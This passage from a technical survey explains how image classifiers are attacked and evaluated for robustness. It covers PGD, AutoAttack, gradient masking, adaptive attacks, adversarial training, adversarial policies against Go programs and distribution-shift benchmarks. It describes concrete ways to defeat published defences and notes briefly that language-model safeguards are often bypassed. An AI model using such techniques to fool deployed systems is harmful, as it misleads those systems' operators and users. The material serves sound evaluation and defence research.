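5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

On CIFAR-10, they set ε to 8 and α to 2, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with an original value of 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 103 and the gradient is positive three times in a row, it moves to 105, then 107, then 108, where the projection stops it.

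Mądry and colleagues applied several attacks to one network that they had trained to resist them:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row. An evaluator who tried only FGSM would have reported a robust accuracy about ten points higher than one who ran 20 steps of PGD. The last two rows are black-box attacks computed on a substitute model, and the one computed on the ordinary copy did hardly any damage.

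Restarting the search from several random points also helps, because a single run can get stuck. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, 40 steps of PGD reduced a similar network's accuracy to 93.2%. Using 100 steps reduced it to 91.8%, and 20 restarts of 100 steps each reduced it to 89.3%.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly equal. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, since later, stronger attacks reduced its accuracy only to about 44%, but it fails badly for networks whose gradients are misleading.

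### Automatic step sizes and a better loss

PGD requires someone to choose a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which leaves only the number of steps to the evaluator. It begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and keeps some momentum from the previous move. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

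- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. For a run of 100 steps, the rule puts the checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The search thus explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

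A second problem is the loss function. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 10, 8 and 5, and the first is correct. The usual cross-entropy loss converts the scores to probabilities, which gives the correct class about 88%. If a designer multiplies all scores by 100, the network makes the same decisions, but the probability of the correct class differs from 1 by only about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer working with ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds that difference to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

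Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the raw scores z before conversion to probabilities:

DLR = −(z_correct − z_best other) / (z_highest − z_third highest).

In the example, the DLR loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and multiplying all scores by 100 does not change it. The loss becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score. On 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, the new loss lowered accuracy more than the new step rule did. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to DLR lowered it to 48.53%.

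### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that an evaluator cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, which tries to reach each of nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat. It also tries nine targets.
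- Square Attack, a black-box random search that runs the network up to 5,000 times per image and uses only the output scores.

Testing with a variety of attacks matters because different defences defeat different attacks. One published CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 93.52% on clean data and 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of APGD. The second figure would have made it by far the most robust CIFAR-10 model of its time, but the targeted DLR attack reduced its accuracy to 0.00%.

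Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models without random components, all from recent papers. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of them. For one model with a clean accuracy of 92.82%, robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. They used the same settings for every model, without special knowledge of each defence, so the errors came from weak original tests.

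An image that survives AutoAttack may still be vulnerable to another attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs to show only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check, but a failed attack shows only that a search with a particular loss and number of steps did not find one.

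A certificate can narrow the possible range of a model's robust accuracy by proving a lower limit. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. For most CIFAR-10 models, the proved limit is much lower, or there is none.

### How defences passed weak tests

Gradient masking is a defect that makes gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues described three ways a defence's design can cause it. Some defences contain an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed for one random draw does not suit the next. Still others put the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

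Each of these obstacles to computing a useful gradient has a standard workaround. For example, some defences round every pixel to a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. Tiny changes usually don't affect the rounded picture, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding when they ran the defence forwards, but computed the gradient as if rounding had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is approximate, but accurate enough to find adversarial examples over many steps. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that repeat a computation many times, they rewrote the search in terms of other variables, for which the gradient neither vanishes nor explodes.

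"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model stated in the defence's original paper. The other two defences used adversarial training.

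The usual explanation at the time was that defenders had not tried adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for the specific defence being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 recent defences they selected from three leading conferences. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended baseline model.

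Tramèr and colleagues did not choose the 13 defences at random. They picked ones that illustrated different ideas and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period was worthless. But peer review and an adaptive test by the defence's own designers were not enough to detect a false claim. The new attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers.

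Several mistakes recurred. Some teams reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others maximised a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even an attack that found the highest possible loss could miss an adversarial example. Many added adversarial training to their defence but generated the training examples with a weak attack, and the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

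Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. This also limits AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein recommend only as a minimum test for new defences. Researchers have continued to overestimate the robustness of some defences since 2020. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, describes defences that use an image-generating model to clean an input before classifying it. Their apparent robustness collapsed once other researchers computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

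### Checks on an attack test

An evaluator can often detect a faulty test without knowing the true robust accuracy, because some patterns of results are impossible or very unlikely if the attack is working. Athalye and colleagues list most of the following signs:

- **More steps.** An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step. If FGSM beats PGD, then PGD is getting stuck. The evaluator should also keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling.
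- **Random restarts.** If accuracy falls substantially with each new starting point, the search has not finished. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, going from 1 to 20 restarts at 100 steps still removed 2.5 points.
- **Black-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a stronger black-box result means that the gradients are misleading.
- **Random search.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not uncover adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
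- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should fall as ε grows, and an attacker with no limit should be able to bring it to 0%.

Checking a model with larger perturbation budgets takes little effort and has exposed false results. If ε is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give the same answer for all of them, so with ten equally large classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is impossible.

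The black-box check would have exposed the weakness of a defence called k-winners-take-all. In each layer, the network keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input switches many units on or off and makes the gradient useless. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy was 32.34% under the best gradient-based attack, 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 18.50% under all four attacks together.

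Passing these checks is not proof either, because a model may have misleading gradients that produce none of these signs. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and warn that following it blindly will probably do harm. Their guide also reports that, in the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. By 2020, the designers of all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had released their code or supplied it on request, which makes independent testing much faster.

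Reporting accuracy at several budgets instead of one also helps. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe the procedure of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on industrial AI. The engineer first sets the largest acceptable loss of performance at a given disturbance strength. If the model narrowly misses this target, the engineer lowers the strength until the loss is acceptable, which shows how strong a disturbance the model can tolerate. The programme's tools include PGD and other attacks as well as blur and noise.

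### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the average of the worst loss within the budget, instead of the average loss on unaltered images:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all permitted changes.

Developers approximate this maximum with an attack. For each batch of training images, they run several steps of PGD against the current network, then adjust the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. The network changes after every batch, so they have to generate new adversarial examples each time.

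A network's robustness depends heavily on the quality of the attack used to train it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained only on FGSM examples at the full budget learned to classify those examples but had no robustness against PGD. Network size also matters. When the group trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to one class.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training and usually reduces clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with a ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

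Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, and the adversarially trained one gets 45.8% of them right. If a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker, the two networks are equally accurate overall when

95.2(1 − q) = 87.3(1 − q) + 45.8q,

which gives q ≈ 0.15. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes in total. The threshold is lower where a mistake on an attacked input costs more than an ordinary one.

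The MNIST results of Tsipras and colleagues are one exception to this loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues found another on the same data set. They combined adversarial training with dropout and reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. They attributed the gain to a regularising effect, meaning that the extra examples stopped the network from fitting its training data too closely. But on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, the loss has appeared consistently.

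Adversarial training is the main defence that has survived repeated independent attacks, but Athalye and colleagues note that training against L∞ changes gives only limited robustness under other norms. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models. It also judges that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

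### The RobustBench record and human performance

RobustBench, a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, ranks published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack so readers can compare them on equal terms. Its maintainers count more than 2,000 papers on the subject and say it is still unclear which approaches really work.

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy has risen slowly. The version of Mądry and colleagues' network that Croce and Hein tested had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. By 2019, a model trained with additional data had reached 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. Two models from 2023 raised the record for robust accuracy to 70.69% and then 71.07%, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to about 74% in 2024. Over the same period, the best clean accuracy of models without defences came close to 100%.

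Bartoldson and colleagues obtained their result mostly through scale. They trained on 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained many smaller networks to estimate how robustness grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. The fitted curves level off at about 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

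That forecast extends the measured range by a factor of about a billion, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. It is much safer to conclude that larger versions of present methods will not solve the problem at any affordable cost.

The same paper suggests that 100% is the wrong target. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would also be about 90%. For roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. An altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to most viewers. The best model is 26 points below 100%, but by this estimate it would be only about 16 points behind people.

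This finding also qualifies Yang and colleagues' evidence from distances between image classes. A change of 8/255 can apparently make people see another class, or no clear class, in some of these tiny pictures. The human study was small, and attacks on a robust network tend to produce images that also confuse people, so the 90% figure may not apply to attacks on other models.

Small differences on the leaderboard can also be due to chance. If a model classifies 70% of 1,000 attacked images correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about ±3 points. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet because of its size, so their results on that data set have roughly this margin. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the margin is about ±0.9 points. The two records of 2023 differ by 0.38 points, or 38 images. Comparing the two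 models image by image is a better way to test whether such a difference is real, because it removes the variation due to how hard the sampled images happen to be for both models.

The margin of error covers only the choice of test images. A weak attack adds another error that always makes the model look better, and a larger test set doesn't reduce it. Talluri cites a later attack that found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. He also cites evidence that TRADES, the training method behind the 74% model, can mask gradients under some settings. This evidence is a reason to test leading models with more than the standard four attacks, though it doesn't show that the record is wrong.

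### Are small changes the wrong test?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that research on small changes rarely describes a real attacker who would be limited to them. A spammer, for example, can write any message that delivers his advertisement. He has no original text to stay close to, and he doesn't care whether the recipient notices something odd. If attackers are free to choose their inputs, a model's accuracy on images within 8/255 of ordinary photographs may be a poor measure of its security.

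The objection is right about most security claims, but attacks limited to small input changes can still expose weak models, as Carlini and colleagues argue. If researchers cannot solve a problem with exact rules and tiny images, there is little reason to trust claims about problems with looser rules.

A good score under one kind of limit does not carry over to others. Talluri summarises MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing. In his own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of change.

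The board game Go allows a test without artificial limits, because its rules define exactly what an opponent may do. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go badly and amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

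KataGo trained by playing itself and showed its strength against ordinary opponents, but neither set of games contained enough of these positions to reveal the weakness. Although it played well on average, an opponent who searched for failures found one that worked nearly every time.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair this weakness: training on hand-made positions of this type, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but none withstood attackers newly trained against them. As with the image defences, testing only against known attacks would have made some programs look more robust than they were. Go has fully specified rules and a clear winner, so vague rules cannot explain the failure.

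### Why language models are harder to evaluate

For an image classifier, an evaluator can state the permitted changes in one line and check automatically whether an attack has worked. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that neither is true of large language models. An attacker may write any text, so there is no natural limit on the changes. Whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement, and evaluators commonly leave it to another model, which also makes mistakes.

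Searching for attacks is also harder with text. Gradient methods suit images because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text consists of separate words or word parts, and automatic searches over them are slow and often fail. People frequently find weaknesses that these searches miss, so a low success rate for an automatic attack may reflect the attack's limits more than the model's robustness, much as it did for image defences with masked gradients. If a model is available only through an online service, the company may also change or withdraw it, so later researchers cannot repeat the test.

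Researchers have repeatedly bypassed language model safeguards that seemed effective in earlier tests. Until evaluators agree on what an attacker may do and what counts as a failure, a reported attack success rate for a language model will support a weaker conclusion than robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 does.

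## Testing a model on shifted data

The attacks in the previous section search for the worst input within a budget. A test on shifted data instead measures average accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack, such as a new camera or hospital. A developer can obtain such inputs by repeating the original data collection, by corrupting existing test images, by gathering data from new places or times, or by leaving one kind of example out of the training data. The more realistic the change, the harder it usually is to tell which part of it caused a failure.

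### Re-collected test sets

The mildest of these tests repeats the procedure that produced the original test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team followed the original labelling instructions to select 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the dataset's makers had used. For ImageNet, the team gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, paid online workers to check them, and kept 10,000.

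Every model lost accuracy on the new images: between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. The losses followed a regular pattern. On CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent,

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

For example, a model with an original accuracy of 95.9% should score about 89.4% on the new images, and it scored 89.7%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. PNASNet and NASNet, two of the top four ImageNet models, came from automated architecture search. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, within a percentage point of the corresponding line for ImageNet.

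Losses of this size are too large to be due to chance, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of at most one point. They also don't fit the pattern expected if developers had caused them by tuning models on the same test images for almost ten years. Later models have had more tuning, so they should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but each extra point on the original test set came with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder.

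An experiment with three versions of the new ImageNet set supports their view. The workers looked at grids of 48 candidate images and picked those that showed a named class. In the version closest to the original test set, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image, and the models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. In a version with an average of 85%, they scored 3.2 points lower, and in one with 93% they scored 2.1 points higher. All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. The percentage for each image comes from only about ten workers, so even the closest version may not match the original exactly.

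Testing a model on newly collected images shows how much its accuracy depends on unintended changes in data collection, but not which features of the new images cause the errors. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new images, so whatever makes the new ones harder seems to affect models more than people.

### Synthetic corruptions

When testers alter the original test images instead of collecting new ones, they know what caused any drop in accuracy. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including noise, blur, snow, fog, changes in brightness and heavy compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so a full test uses 75 altered copies of the validation set.

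Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each model with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Let E₁, …, E₅ be a model's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and let A₁, …, A₅ be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruption types. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error from its five error rates before taking the ratio, so it compares only the errors added by corruption.

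For example, suppose that under fog a model has error rates of 32%, 44%, 56%, 68% and 80%, and AlexNet has 64%, 72%, 80%, 88% and 96%. The corruption error is 280/400, or 70%. If the model's error rate on clean data is 24% and AlexNet's is 44%, the relative corruption error is (280 − 120)/(400 − 220), or 89%. The model makes 30% fewer errors than AlexNet in fog, but fog adds nearly as many errors for the model as for AlexNet.

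Real networks showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had a clean error of 23.9%, which is 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7%, so its errors on corrupted images were only 23% lower than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative corruption error from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate in general.

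The mCE gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, so fog and snow count as much as blur. A developer whose cameras work indoors should therefore look at the results for each type separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions. They cite earlier research in which networks trained on one kind of blur did not become robust to other kinds, so a good score after such training may not carry over to corruptions outside the benchmark.

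### Changes of hospital, place and time

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *WILDS* that robustness to synthetic changes may not carry over to the changes that occur in practical use. They assembled ten data sets from practical applications in which the test data come from different hospitals, regions, years or users than the training data, or in which some groups matter more than their share of the data would imply. The table gives results for models trained in the ordinary way.

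| Data set | Task and change | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | tumours in tissue images, new hospital | average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| FMoW | land use in satellite images, later years | accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| GlobalWheat | wheat heads in photographs, new continent | average accuracy over locations | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| CivilComments | toxic online comments, by group mentioned | accuracy for the worst group | 92.2% (all groups) | 56.0% |
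| Py150 | code completion, new projects | accuracy on method and class names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups that the tester has defined in advance. It matters because an overall average can hide poor accuracy on a small group. A classifier with 94.1% accuracy on 95% of comments and 56% on the other 5% has an overall accuracy of 92.2%. A random sample of the original data would also contain these errors, but they would have little effect on clean accuracy because the group is small.

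A model can score lower on new data because the data is harder, even if the shift itself did not cause the loss. The GlobalWheat models, for example, learned to find wheat heads in European fields and were tested on North American ones, where the plants may stand closer together. Koh and colleagues therefore trained another model on a mixture of European and North American images and tested it on North American images. It scored 13.7 points higher than the first, so most of the loss came from unfamiliarity. A similar comparison for FMoW gave a difference of 16.3 points. For Camelyon17, the figure without shift comes from images from the training hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point gap could reflect harder images at the new hospital.

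These results don't show how often real shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose data sets with large drops. They left out others where a real shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects in road scenes from different locations. They also tried three training methods designed for shifted data. These clearly improved performance only on CivilComments, where the best one raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

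### Controlled shifts and weak models

A developer who cannot collect new data can split existing data by one property. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this for trajectory prediction, which means forecasting where road users will move next. From about 45,000 recorded driving scenes, they held back the riskiest 15% for one test and scenes with unusual road layouts for another. All the scenes come from the same collection, so the recording method stays constant while the chosen property changes.

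The percentage by which a model gets worse is not enough to summarise such a test. To show this, Navarro and colleagues included a deliberately weak model that receives neither a map nor the positions of other road users. On the unusual road layouts, its error fell by 4.5%, while the error of Wayformer, a much larger model that uses both, rose by 8.0%. By this measure the weak model is more robust. But its error was still 7.68 metres, compared with 2.93 metres for Wayformer, measured from the true final position to the nearest of each model's six forecasts. The weak model probably improved because the held-back scenes consist mostly of straight roads, where simply continuing the previous path works fairly well.

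Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores, "quality" and "stability". Both divide a reference error by the model's error, so a value above 1 means the model has a lower error than the reference. The reference is the weak model for quality, and the same type of model on a random division of the data for stability.

On road layouts, Wayformer's quality for final position is 8.04/2.72 = 2.96 in familiar scenes and 7.68/2.93 = 2.62 in unfamiliar ones. The geometric mean of the two is 2.78. The same calculation for stability gives 0.82 for Wayformer and 1.35 for the weak model. When Navarro and colleagues averaged over all their error measures and tests, the quality ranking of the models was nearly the reverse of the stability ranking.

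The same problem affects safety measures. In the test with risky scenes, a small model called AutoBot predicted paths that came within 25 centimetres of another road user in 3.2% of cases, up from 2.2% in familiar scenes. Wayformer's rate rose from 5.2% to 6.6%. AutoBot's rate rose by about 45%, compared with about 27% for Wayformer, but was still less than half of Wayformer's.

Simulators allow still more control, because a tester can change one part of a scene and repeat the task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 control programs for a robot arm on household tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It makes 22 kinds of change before the robot starts and 20 more while the robot is moving, including moved objects, blocked views and reworded instructions. With the changes made before the start, the success rate of a program called π₀ fell by the fewest percentage points, 25.1, from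 63.8% to 38.6%. MolmoAct2's rate fell by 26.0 points, to 71.2%. As a share of the original success rate, the drop was 39% for π₀ and 27% for MolmoAct2, so the ranking depends on whether the tester compares percentage points or shares.

A report on shifted data should therefore give the accuracy before and after the change as well as the difference.

### Models with equal clean accuracy

Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per test and attributed the differences in its results to the shift. But repeating the same training can produce models that perform differently on shifted data even when their clean accuracy is equal. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial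 weights. The table shows the copies' results on ImageNet, on four ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
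| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The random seed greatly affects accuracy under some severe corruptions but has very little effect under other changes. Under pixelation, the range within two standard deviations of the average accuracy is about 15% to 25%. Clean accuracy did not predict which networks would do well on the corrupted images, because the correlation between the two accuracies was too weak to distinguish from zero. The spread was much smaller in absolute terms on ObjectNet, which contains real photographs.

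D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and procedure allow many models with nearly the same clean accuracy and do not determine which one results. They distinguish it from cases in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. In one such case, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining would probably produce the same fault, because the marks help on the training data. With underspecification, a fault may appear in one training run but not in another.

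If equally accurate models differ under a relevant stress test, a developer can choose the one that performs better on that test without giving up clean accuracy. The trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not rule this out, because it limits only how robust a model can be at a given clean accuracy.

The same team found signs of underspecification in medical models, though with smaller samples. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, but the difference was still significant in a test that accounted for sample size (p = 0.007). For ten copies of a skin-condition model, the variation was significant for only one of four skin types (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence after four tests.

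D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model, on general text, then trained each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, but in some of them the association between a profession and a gender closely followed US employment statistics, while in others it did so much less.

### How well clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

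The best case for relying on clean accuracy comes from comparing models that differ widely in quality. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple linear classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar and shifted data. They plotted Φ⁻¹ of one accuracy against Φ⁻¹ of the other, where Φ is the Gaussian probability function from the formulas for noise. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a straight line can fit the whole range.

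For many shifts, nearly all the models lay close to one line. R², the share of the variation the line accounts for, was 0.995 for the re-collected CIFAR-10 set, 0.996 for the re-collected ImageNet set, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line instead of away from it. Miller and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which Taori and colleagues found linear trends for ImageNet models on ObjectNet and video frames.

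This regularity is stronger than the domain-adaptation bound implies, since the bound only limits how far shifted accuracy can fall. If a developer is choosing between models with clean accuracies of 80% and 95% and expects a mild natural shift, the 95% model will very likely remain better. Its accuracy may still fall well below 95%, so the line is more useful for ranking models than for deciding whether one is good enough.

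Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical example of how such a line can arise. Each of two classes has a mean, and inputs vary around it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let m be the distance from the class mean to a linear classifier's boundary. Its clean accuracy is then Φ(m/σ). The shift multiplies the means by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the class means apart or together by a distance β along a random direction. Let r be the part of that direction at right angles to the boundary, on a scale from −1 to 1. The new accuracy is

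Φ((αm + βr) / (γσ)).

When the inputs have many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any fixed boundary, so r is close to zero. In that case

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy),

which is the same straight line for every linear classifier. With α/γ = 0.7, a clean accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, and 99% becomes 94.8%. The order of the models stays the same.

The example also shows why the relation does not extend to attacks. An adversary who knows the boundary can choose a direction with r = −1. Suppose β/(γσ) = 2 and each input has 3,072 values. A random direction typically changes the fraction inside Φ by about 0.04, but the adversary lowers it by 2, so the classifier with 99% clean accuracy scores 35.5% instead of 94.8%. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can also have boundaries at different angles, so a direction that greatly harms one may barely affect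 the other.

The results of D'Amour and colleagues are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues, because a line can fit models with accuracies from 20% to 98% very closely and still be useless for ranking 50 models that differ by a tenth of a point. For neuroevolution, this suggests that selecting for clean accuracy may also improve accuracy under mild shifts as long as the candidates differ widely in clean accuracy. Late in a search, when the best candidates are nearly tied, their clean scores may not help predict which will perform better under a severe corruption.

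### Where the relation weakens or reverses

For some shifts, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data weakens, even when models differ widely. When Miller and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with independent Gaussian noise in every value, R² fell to 0.44. Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together in photographs but not in this noise. When they used noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Their mathematical example predicts this difference because it assumes that a shift changes the size of the variation but not its pattern.

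The relation was even weaker for the tissue images in Camelyon17. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. The task has two possible answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. The variation remained after the team averaged ten training runs of each model, so random seeds do not fully explain it. Artificially varying the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it. For a task like this, a developer has little choice but to test on data from another hospital.

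Sometimes models with higher clean accuracy do worse after the shift. Suppose one classifier of skin photographs ignores the ink marks and is right 85% of the time with or without them. Another uses the marks and scores 92% on the original photographs, but 75% on new ones without marks. Someone choosing between them by clean accuracy would pick the second, which is worse on the new photographs.

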